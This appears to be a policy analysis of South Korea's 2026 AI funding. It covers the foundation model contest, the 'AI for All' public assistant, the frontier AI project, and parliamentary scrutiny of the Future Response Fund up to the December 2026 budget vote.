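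By early December 2026 the ministry had published no budget line, numerical target or lead agency for the industrial track. The September proposal, as 서 described it, set aside 1.86 trillion won for AI services and their use. The only project it named under that heading was a public chatbot service, with 250 billion won. Funding for the industrial track may well be included in the other 1.6 trillion. A separate part of the budget, for "physical AI" (AI that controls robots and machines), also includes some money for factories.

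The government may be planning to spend a good deal on industrial AI, but it is impossible to tell how much of that is for this track or what would count as success. 김 reported that Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, proposed judging the AI budget by how many companies grow because of AI and how much economic value it creates. A simpler test would be to count the factories that still pay for a Korean model a year after their subsidy ends.

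### Learning from use

Eom also described a loop in which data from real use improves the models. Suppose a law firm drafts contracts with a Korean model. Its lawyers rewrite or delete some of the clauses, and the developer trains the next version on those corrections. If that version makes fewer mistakes, more firms use it and produce more corrections.

Customers who choose a Korean model to keep their data confidential are the least likely to share their corrections, because those corrections could improve a next version that may also serve their competitors. If a customer runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer sees none of that use. The contest rewards teams for publishing their weights, which encourages this kind of use, even though they learn the least from it.

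Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, asked the government for standard contracts and security systems that would let smaller manufacturers share data without revealing trade secrets. Something like this is probably necessary, because otherwise most of the data will come from ordinary consumers, who accept terms of use more readily than manufacturers do.

### AI for All

AI for All is a separate government programme to give everyone in the country a free assistant built mainly on Korean models, and it opens on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The ministry has chosen three consortia, led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, to run competing services.

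At least half of each service must use Korean models that meet the independence standard of the foundation model project, and at least 30 percent must use Korean models from other companies. The consortia may use foreign models only for tasks that Korean models cannot easily do, such as very difficult reasoning. These rules come from a July briefing reported in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* (안, 2026). An official at the briefing said that models from eliminated teams could count as Korean.

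All three remaining teams take part in the programme. *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수* (안 and 정, 2026) reports that SK Telecom uses its own A.X K2, Kakao's consortium includes LG AI Research, and KT uses models from Upstage. KT also planned to use models from Motif, which the ministry eliminated on 18 August, partly because its model was not usable enough. The ministry approved KT's consortium on 28 August.

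KT's service shows what one of the teams actually contributes. At a briefing on 7 October, covered in 안's *"여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지"⋯KT '모두의 AI', '실행형 AI' 겨냥* (2026), the consortium explained how it should handle a holiday. With Upstage's account of what its two models do, the process would look roughly like this:

1. The user asks for help planning a trip.
2. Solar Mini 4, a fast model that is cheap to run, works out what kind of request it is.
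3. The service looks for places to stay that fit the user's dates and tastes. If this takes more complicated reasoning, the larger Solar Pro 4 does it.
4. The service takes the user to a booking, adds it to a calendar and sends a reminder before the trip.

The last step is the risky one because a model that misunderstands a request could book something the user does not want. The head of search at Daum, the web portal in KT's consortium, said it was still discussing with partners how much authority the service should have over final actions, and would study wrong bookings during the test period. The first version will not handle most personal identifiers. For an application form, it will explain what to write and let the user enter the details. This protects people's data but makes the service less useful for the paperwork that many people would most like to hand over.

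KT's platform uses the same format as OpenAI for connecting software to models, so KT can add other Korean models or replace Upstage's fairly easily. Upstage therefore has to stay better or cheaper than its rivals to keep the business. This competition is probably healthier than another round of panel scoring.

The three consortia began closed tests on 16 October, according to 유 (2026), in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*. A ministry official had explained in September how the 250 billion won for 2027 would be divided, in an exchange that iNews24 published:

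| Purpose | Amount (billion won) |
|---|---|
| Renting about 2,000 B200 GPUs | 170 |
| Direct support, 10 billion for each consortium | 30 |
| Expanding the range of AI agents | 50 |
| Total | 250 |

At the 10 million daily users the ministry expects, each chip would serve 5,000 people, at a cost of 17,000 won per user per year, or about 1,400 won a month. A service on that budget can't send every question to its largest model, which is why KT also wants a small one.

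Until the 2027 money arrives, the consortia share 512 government chips. At the same ratio, these could serve about 2.6 million people a day, so a successful launch might well overload them unless the companies add their own chips. From about March, the ministry will probably give more GPU money to the most-used services.

### ChatGPT's lead

Eom presented figures from the tracking service Mobile Index showing that about 91 percent of the people in Korea who used an AI app in October used ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 18.76 million monthly users, 44 percent more than a year earlier. Claude came second after growing from 140,000 users to 2.1 million. Korean developers therefore have to win users from two fast-growing American products.

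SK Telecom, Kakao and KT each aimed for 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026. Eom's figures imply that about 20.6 million people in Korea use AI apps. If nobody used more than one of the new services, the three companies would need 15 million users between them, equal to nearly three-quarters of that number, about two weeks after launch. The targets may be more realistic than they sound, because Kakao runs the messaging app that most Koreans already use, and SK Telecom's assistant will also answer phone calls and text messages, which should bring in older people who have never installed an AI app. But people who try a free service in December may be back on ChatGPT by February.

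On 1 December Bae told the cabinet that the service would be free and about as good as paid foreign AI. He was also considering vouchers and "data dividends" to attract users, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026). A data dividend would presumably pay people for letting the companies use their data, which might help with the loop that Eom described. *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'* (송, 2026) gives the claimed level as 90 percent of paid versions. Like the 95 percent target, this figure depends on who picks the tests.

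Kim Se-woong, a Kakao vice president, said in September that Korean services might struggle for now to beat the American companies on performance alone, and that Kakao would compete on convenience. That sounds like the right strategy, since an American chatbot cannot easily issue a Korean residence certificate or book an appointment at a local hospital.

The 91 percent figure for ChatGPT measures which apps people open on their phones, so it matters less for factories. A manufacturer that wants a model on its own servers will mostly compare Korean open-weight models with Chinese ones. Phone habits could still carry over to offices, where employees tend to ask for the assistant they use at home.

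### The third stage and the fourth round

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage have until the end of January 2027 to finish their third-stage models. The evaluation is in mid-February, and the ministry will support the two winners in the fourth round that follows. Some accounts, including Nam's report of the October briefing and Kan and colleagues' summary of the original plan, put the selection of the winners at the end of 2026, but the ministry's statement on the night of the October briefing gave February.

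The three teams started without knowing how the ministry would judge them. On 2 October Ryu said the ministry was still discussing the criteria with the teams and would ask the companies to sign a confirmation that they understood the final version, according to ZDNet Korea. The signatures should prevent a repeat of the arguments over Naver and Motif, but they do not give the teams more time. If response time and running costs count for a lot, a team should build a smaller model than it would for the Artificial Analysis index, and it has to choose the size near the start of training.

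On 1 September, Kim Jang-hyun, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, said that if usability is going to matter again, the ministry should set specific targets and milestones so that companies can prepare properly and accept the result.

### What the finalists were promised

The ministry has described the winners' prize in several ways.

| Date | What officials said about support in 2027 | Source |
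|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 2025 | Each finalist gets 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027 | Nam |
| 18 August 2026 | A "new competitive system" will start in 2027 | Money Today |
| 2 October, briefing | The ministry is considering whether to keep the original form of support | 안 |
| 2 October, briefing | The GPUs stay, and finalists can join the frontier project or specialise | Nam |
| 2 October, that night | The fourth round goes ahead as planned | ZDNet Korea |
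| 18 November | Support continues after the third stage | 안 |

The two accounts of the October briefing are not entirely consistent. The written statement is the safest guide, and it supports the original figure of 1,000 GPUs for each finalist. Eom was less specific in November, promising general support and saying that discussion in the National Assembly would clarify how the old project related to the frontier one.

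The choice that Nam reported is also limited, because finalists can choose to specialise but must apply to join the frontier project. The ministry has not explained whether a finalist that wins frontier funding would also keep its 1,000 older GPUs, or whether one that applies and loses could return to specialised work on the original terms. Both answers affect whether applying is worth the risk.

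The incentive that Ryu was considering could apply in either track, but he gave no amount or form for it.

### Finalists and outsiders

The case for giving the finalists some incentive is fairly strong. The companies joined a contest whose last two contestants would become the country's leading developers, and each has trained at least two large models under its rules. The government then proposed a much larger prize that anyone can apply for. Ryu spoke of the finalists' expected benefits and their trust in government policy. If the government ignores both, companies will be more cautious about its next contest, and several already stayed out of this one.

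But if the frontier call were as close as the August evaluation, a bonus of just five points would be enough for a finalist to win the money over a company with a better proposal.

The ministry could avoid most of this conflict by rewarding finalists only in the industrial track. It could give them the promised GPUs and help them find customers, and let them keep both regardless of the frontier call's outcome. In that call, it could treat a good third-stage result as evidence of ability, provided outsiders can take the same tests. The finalists would then get what the 2025 rules offered without gaining an advantage in competing for money those rules didn't mention.

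Companies other than the two finalists also have a claim to the industrial track's funding. Naver, NC AI and Motif have been expanding in defence, shipbuilding and robotics since the ministry eliminated them, according to 남 (2026), in *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*. The track is meant for these kinds of industries. It would be odd to reserve its funding for two companies chosen mainly for general-purpose models when others may have more experience in these industries.

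In August, Ryu ruled out special help for Motif but said the company could apply to other government programmes, 안 reported. That is reasonable if those programmes are open and large enough, but nobody can judge this until the track has a budget.

### Whether Korea needs both kinds of model

Lee Seong-yeob expected users to move to a successful frontier model and wondered whether the foundation model project needed to continue "just to comply with the policy", The Korea Times reported.

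In the September post that iNews24 reported, Bae described the projects as two axes with different purposes. Frontier AI is meant to break through the country's technical limits, while the foundation model project is meant to get Korean AI used throughout industry and society.

The cost of running larger models supports Bae's argument. If the ministry's estimate for AI for All assumed models like A.X K2, running the service on a model like Kimi K3, which uses three times as many parameters per token, would take more than 6,000 B200s and cost over 500 billion won a year instead of 170 billion. The government wants 10 million people to use the free service every day, so it has a good reason to keep smaller models.

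That does not fully answer the objection, because the frontier developer could also train small models on its large model's answers. These might well be better than anything the finalists can build with 1,000 GPUs each. The argument for specialised models is therefore stronger than the argument for having these two companies build them.

The best argument for supporting the finalists through 2027 is that their models already exist, while a Korean frontier model probably will not before 2028. The support gives industry something to use in the meantime, and its rental value is about 160 billion won for both finalists, or 3 percent of the planned frontier investment. This seems a fair price, especially since it also keeps the government's promise. After 2027 Lee's argument gets much stronger, and the ministry should be ready to stop funding general-purpose models that few customers have chosen.

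Choi Kyoung-jin wanted the government to define what the frontier model should achieve and how long development should take, and suggested that it consider upgrading existing models. Without a clear goal for the frontier project, it's hard to decide what to leave to the industrial track. If the frontier model must also be good at law and manufacturing, for example, both tracks will need the same court records and machine data.

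Choi's warning about paying twice for data follows from this, and the equity plan increases the risk. If the state buys shares in a company and the company buys the data, the data presumably belongs to the company. The finalists would have no right to use it, so the state might have to pay for similar material again. The ministry could prevent this by negotiating licences that cover both tracks, or by making the frontier developer share certain datasets as a condition of the investment. Publishers will charge more for a licence that covers several developers, but probably less than for separate licences.

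### The state as first customer

The day after the National Assembly passed the budget, several people in industry and universities told 김 that the government also needed to create a market for Korean AI. Ko argued that the state should be the first customer, and that public bodies should buy commercial Korean services and build as few chatbots of their own as possible. This is because a startup with good technology but no sales record struggles to find other buyers, and a contract with a public body such as a tax office gives it a sale it can show to a bank.

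Ko also worried that public AI services would take business from private companies. Private companies build AI for All and can charge for advanced features, and the service gives Korean models users they would otherwise struggle to find. But the basic assistant is free, with no limit on use, so a startup outside the three consortia will find it very hard to sell a general Korean chatbot. It would do better to sell a specialised tool, such as one for reading medical scans or checking building permits, and the state could help most by buying such tools.

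A purchase also gives the ministry better information than a grant. A team will accept free GPUs whether or not anyone wants its model, while a hospital that has to pay from its own budget will first compare the model with a Chinese or American one. But officials might buy a Korean service because they have to, and then nobody would use it. To avoid this, the ministry could pay based on use, as it already plans to do with much of the GPU money for AI for All.

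Chae Hyo-geun of the Korean IT services industry association suggested helping smaller manufacturers use existing AI services, since few of them can afford to build and run their own systems. Chae proposed linking this help to existing smart-factory and automation schemes for small firms, and expected the Ministry of SMEs and Startups to play an important part. That ministry already knows which factories have the sensors and records that a specialised model needs, so it may be better placed than the science ministry to run this part of the track.

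## Parliamentary scrutiny and the budget vote, October to December 2026

Before the ministry could start the frontier project, the National Assembly had to pass the 2027 budget and a law creating the fund that would pay for the project. Each autumn the Assembly's committees audit the ministries through long public hearings and demands for documents, and the science committee questioned Bae on 6 and 23 October, before either vote. Most of the reported questions about the frontier project came from Park Jeong-ha of the People Power Party, the main opposition party.

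### Who decided, and where the records were

On 6 October Park asked who had decided to invest 4.6 trillion won, and where and how, and told Bae to produce the papers from the meetings. He also asked whether Bae and a few colleagues had settled it among themselves. Bae replied that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the fiscal authorities and the presidential office. He said the work was still at the stage of generating ideas and some of the minutes were not yet in order. When Park asked again, Bae said he would have to consult the other ministries and the presidential office about the papers, as 서 reported.

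This description was strange because the project had been in the government's budget proposal for five weeks, with separate prices for the chips and the data.

By 23 October Bae had given a firmer answer, saying that officials had kept minutes of only some meetings and that the ministry had handed over everything it had formally recorded. Park complained that he had not received even the internal document in which officials propose a decision for approval. He also wanted the draft budget that the ministry had sent to the fiscal authorities on 29 May. Bae said those authorities objected because no ministry had ever given the Assembly such a draft, but that Park's office could come and read it.

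Ministries bargain with the fiscal authorities over these drafts and would be less frank if every early figure became public. That is a better reason to withhold the draft than the lack of a precedent, which is a poor reason by itself. Letting Park read the draft is a fair compromise if the aim is to check the date and the amount, though it doesn't help anyone outside his office.

Bae also denied that the president had ordered the project. According to ZDNet Korea, he had explained it at a fiscal strategy meeting that the president attended, and again in the ministry's work report, but had not heard the president's reaction directly.

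Bae was clear about who proposed the project but less clear about who settled its size. In July he had told reporters that a frontier model would cost about 3.5 trillion won or more, and on 1 September the cabinet approved 4.675 trillion won. If nobody took minutes when the larger figure was agreed between those dates, lawmakers may never find out why it was chosen.

### The 16 trillion won company

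At the second hearing, Park put the project's total at 16 trillion won, 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. He argued that a company with that much capital could give a particular group a monopoly privilege. According to 서, he also asked whether raising the 11 trillion won would put pressure on businesses.

The 5 trillion figure rounds up the state's planned investment. The 11 trillion figure is harder to trace. It is about twice what Ryu had implied, and the reported exchanges do not show Bae confirming or correcting it. The sum to raise would be about fifty times the equity that Hyundai's affiliates put into their own GPU company.

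Park worries both that a share in the frontier company would be a privilege and that the government might pressure companies to invest. These could both be true, but for different companies, since investors should not need pressure to accept a privilege. In that case, the lead developer would get the chips and the control, while other firms would put in money because they did not want to refuse the government. The mobile operators, for example, might find a request from the ministry hard to turn down because it also regulates them.

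Bae responded to the first worry by saying the ministry had replaced its original plan for the two finalists with an open call and an equity investment to avoid favouring particular companies. The open call answers the charge that the ministry had already picked the winner. The equity investment doesn't affect who receives the chips, though it does answer a separate complaint that the state would be giving money away.

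Neither measure protects companies from pressure to invest, and Bae does not seem to have addressed this. The ministry could address it fairly easily by letting applicants choose their own investors and keeping officials from approaching companies on their behalf.

### "AI Daejang-dong"

Park's strongest allegation was a comparison with Daejang-dong, a property development in Seongnam from when Lee Jae-myung, now the president, was the city's mayor. A small group of private investors made enormous profits from it. Prosecutors charged Lee over the affair, and he denies wrongdoing.

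On 6 October Park said the government had too little to show for its publicity, and that some people were even talking about an "AI Daejang-dong project", according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*. Bae replied that the old project's second evaluation had confirmed Korea's position as the world's third AI power, and that many startups were taking part as well as large companies. He said the frontier project had come out of a good deal of discussion and had not "fallen from the sky".

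On the morning of 23 October, Park made the allegation in his own name. He wondered whether the government wanted to create jobs for its political allies and "another reservoir", apparently meaning a hidden pool of money, according to 송 (2026), in *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문*. His evidence was that the government had budgeted more than 4 trillion won on the basis of three pages of material.

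If that is right, it is a serious criticism of how the ministry planned the project, but it is not evidence of corruption. In the reported exchanges, Park did not name a company that stood to profit or a person in line for a job. The comparison with Daejang-dong is also premature, because that case was about how profits had been shared out, and the frontier project had no company, investors or contract. The comparison does usefully show that a public-private venture can go wrong through its shareholder agreement. Lawmakers had not seen one for the frontier project because nobody had written it yet.

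Bae's rebuttal seemed to contradict his earlier statement. On 6 October he had called the frontier project a separate addition to the foundation model project, as reported in 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속…프런티어 AI는 별도 추가*. On 23 October he said he did not think of the two as separate, according to 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "독파모와 프론티어 AI, 별개 사업 아냐"…'AI 대장동' 정면 반박*. He presumably meant that the projects have separate budgets and selections, but that the frontier project builds on the foundation model project's technology.

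Linking the projects shows that the government did not invent the new one from nothing, but it strengthens the finalists' claim to the money. Separating them is fairer to outsiders, but the state may then pay twice for the same thing. Han Jun-ho, another lawmaker, had urged the ministry at the first hearing not to use GPUs and money on both projects for the same purpose.

### The Future Response Fund

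The equity was to come from the Future Response Fund. The ruling Democratic Party, the government and the presidential office had agreed in early July to build the fund from the chip boom's extra tax revenue. Budget minister Park Hong-geun told lawmakers on 8 October that the government would invest the money in young people, growth industries, the regions, and education and talent, the Electronic Times reported.

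The fund takes in domestic tax revenue above the long-term trend. The government expected this excess to be 158.5 trillion won in 2027. It proposed a fund of 162.3 trillion won and planned to spend 45.4 trillion of that on programmes in the first year. The frontier project was a small part of the fund but depended on it completely.

The opposition disliked the fund from the start. In July the People Power Party accused the government of inventing the phrase "additional revenue" to replace the legal term "excess revenue", and called this wordplay that undermined fiscal principles. In September *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다* (임 and 이, 2026) found that more than 7 trillion won of the planned spending would go to cash benefits and other direct support, such as a child allowance and a savings scheme for young people. That was 1.6 trillion won more than the fund would spend on AI.

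Lawmakers from both the People Power Party and the Democratic Party were concerned about the Assembly's control over the fund. A Korean government needs the Assembly's approval for annual and supplementary budgets, but it can change the amount for a fund's major spending item within a set limit without that approval. At a budget committee hearing on 24 August, Lim Lee-ja of the People Power Party said she did not oppose bold investment in AI, but feared the fund would become a permanent supplementary budget that the government could dip into like pocket money. Democratic Party lawmakers supported the fund's purpose but asked the government to respect the Assembly's right to review spending. 박 (2026) reported these exchanges in *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 “국회 통제 필요”*.

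Park Hong-geun answered that the same laws would govern this fund as any other. That did not address the complaint, because Cho Bae-sook, also of the People Power Party, was objecting to one of those laws, the National Finance Act, which lets a government change a fund's plans without returning to the Assembly.

The flexibility is useful because the Korea Development Bank's review or the chip deliveries could take longer than planned. But lawmakers who approve the money before the terms are written have more reason than usual to want another vote if the plan changes.

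### From committee to the vote of 2 December

The finance committee's subcommittee tried to review the fund on 12 November but gave up because the parties disagreed. Three days later, People Power Party members of the finance and budget committees held an emergency press conference. They demanded that the Assembly stop reviewing the fund, which they said had no legal basis, and that the government accept five conditions, according to 이데일리's *국힘 '821조 예산전쟁' 총력전…미래기금 '5대 조건' 수용 압박* (2026).

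The objection about the legal basis was correct at the time. The government had budgeted for the fund before the Assembly passed the law to create it, so lawmakers had to examine the spending and the law together.

The budget subcommittee, which makes the detailed cuts and increases, began work on 16 November and left the fund until later. Ten days before the 2 December legal deadline, the Democratic Party was defending the whole proposal and the People Power Party wanted to cut all 162.3 trillion won of the fund (박, 2026, *예산안 처리 시한 열흘 앞…與 '820조 원안 사수' 野 '미래대응기금 전액 삭감'*). If the opposition had succeeded, the frontier project would have lost its funding without any vote on its merits.

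The subcommittee took up the fund on 26 November. The Electronic Times reported that Na Kyung-won of the People Power Party called the plan a "future ruin fund", said the country should repay its debts when it was earning well, and wanted to move all the money into the ordinary budget. Her argument is reasonable as a point about the chip boom in general. Domestic tax revenue beat expectations by 56.2 trillion won in 2026, of which the government planned to use only 5 trillion to reduce borrowing and up to 40.4 trillion to enlarge the fund.

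The parties reached a deal on the morning of 2 December, keeping the fund but reducing its 2027 programmes from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion. The Assembly passed the budget that day by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026). It also passed the law establishing the fund.

The reduction was a smaller concession than it looks, because the Assembly mostly moved the spending elsewhere. 임 (2026) reports in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* that eleven programmes worth 6.9 trillion won went to the ordinary budget and other funds. They include the child allowance, grants for marriages and births, and rental housing for young people. Spending on the fund's programmes fell by only about 6.4 trillion won, so the remaining programmes must have grown slightly. None of the transfers 임 names concerns AI.

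The fund grew to 201.5 trillion won, mainly because of extra revenue from 2026, and 129.2 trillion of that is a reserve for later years. The account for growth industries, which would presumably provide the money for the frontier track, has 13.7 trillion won to spend in 2027. The planned state investment would use about a third of that.

### A cut or a rounding?

The final budget gives the frontier effort 4.6 trillion won, compared with the 4.7 trillion the ministry mentioned in October. The table compares the September proposal with the ministry's final figures, as reported in 박 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*.

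| | Proposal, 1 September (trillion won) | Final, 2 December (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Total government spending | 820.9 | 825.0 |
| Future Response Fund | 162.3 | 201.5 |
| Programmes paid for by the fund | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| The ministry's budget | 29.648 | 29.729 |
| The ministry's AI spending | 9.421 | 9.4 |
| Chips, data and talent for the frontier effort | 4.675 | 4.6 |

The difference in the last row is very probably rounding, because Park and Bae were already using the lower figure eight weeks before the vote. The ministry's total budget rose by 81.5 billion won during the review, while its AI spending stayed at 9.4 trillion won.

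This is not completely certain, because the ministry seems to have rounded other items normally. The 795.6 billion won proposed in September for its three large AI projects became 0.8 trillion in December, and its non-AI technology budget went from 12.377 trillion to 12.4 trillion. Rounded the same way, 4.675 trillion should have become 4.7 trillion. Either the ministry dropped the last digits for this item alone, as the October figures suggest, or the Assembly also made a small cut.

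Any cut must have been small. If the final figure of 4.6 trillion won is rounded to one decimal place, the true amount is at least 4.55 trillion, so the Assembly removed at most 125 billion won. That is less than 3 percent of the proposal, or the budgeted price of about 325 of the 10,000 chips. The allowance for price rises could easily cover it.

### The conditions the Assembly attached

The Assembly's reported conditions apply to the fund as a whole, and none is specific to the frontier project. The government can now change a major spending item by up to 20 percent without a vote, instead of the 30 percent it had proposed, and the law lets it use the fund's spare money to repay government bonds.

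임 points out that 20 percent of a major item is still a great deal of money. If the chips and data for the frontier project counted as one item of 4.65 trillion won, the government could by itself add or remove 930 billion won, enough for about 2,400 chips. Under the original limit, it could have changed the amount by about 1.4 trillion won.

The fund also has a longer-term problem. The National Assembly Budget Office, which advises lawmakers on public finances, expects above-trend tax revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. The first frontier cluster is likely to be outdated by about then, and the developer will want newer chips. The fund's reserves could pay for them, but youth and regional programmes will also need that money every year. The Assembly has already drawn on the reserves for the 4.1 trillion won it added to the 2027 budget, to avoid issuing more bonds.

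The Assembly could have asked for more in return for the frontier money by requiring the ministry to publish the main terms of the investment before opening the call, and to report to the science committee before paying for the shares. These conditions would have required no extra spending and would have met most of Park's reasonable concerns.

This was partly because the ministry and lawmakers were waiting for each other. The ministry was holding back the details until the budget was final. Lawmakers spent weeks arguing about a fund of more than 160 trillion won, in which the frontier project was a minor item, then approved the money without knowing the terms on which the ministry would invest it.

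### The position in early December

The project now has its budget, and the fund has the legal basis it lacked in October. In its statement on the final budget, the ministry said it would use the 4.6 trillion won to begin developing an independent model on par with the world's best. Reports of the statement on 3 December do not mention a call for applicants or any terms for one.

The timetable from October therefore still seems to apply:

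| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Open call for applicants | December 2026, after the budget vote |
| Third-stage evaluation of the old contest | Mid-February 2027 |
| Selection of the frontier developer | As early as February 2027 |
| Start of development | Soon after selection, so around March 2027 |

Even if the call opens in mid-December, applicants will have only about two months to form alliances, find investors and write their bids. A March start would also leave the Korea Development Bank only a few weeks for its review. The developer could perhaps begin with its own staff and chips while it waits for state funding, but that would favour large companies, because startups could not easily afford this.

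Some people in the industry were already worried about who would benefit. Park Ji-hwan, head of the technology firm Think for BL, told Kim after the vote that the government should correct any gaps in support caused by concentrating the budget on a few recipients. Ko Byung-chul of Keimyung University wanted the government to publish its GPU allocation rules early and reserve some GPUs for small firms and university laboratories. The frontier cluster is meant for one developer or a few, so any reserved GPUs would probably have to come from the government's other purchases.

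Lawmakers can still ask Bae about the terms at ordinary committee meetings. But the next annual audit is not due until autumn 2027, and if the ministry keeps to its timetable, the state will own its shares by then.
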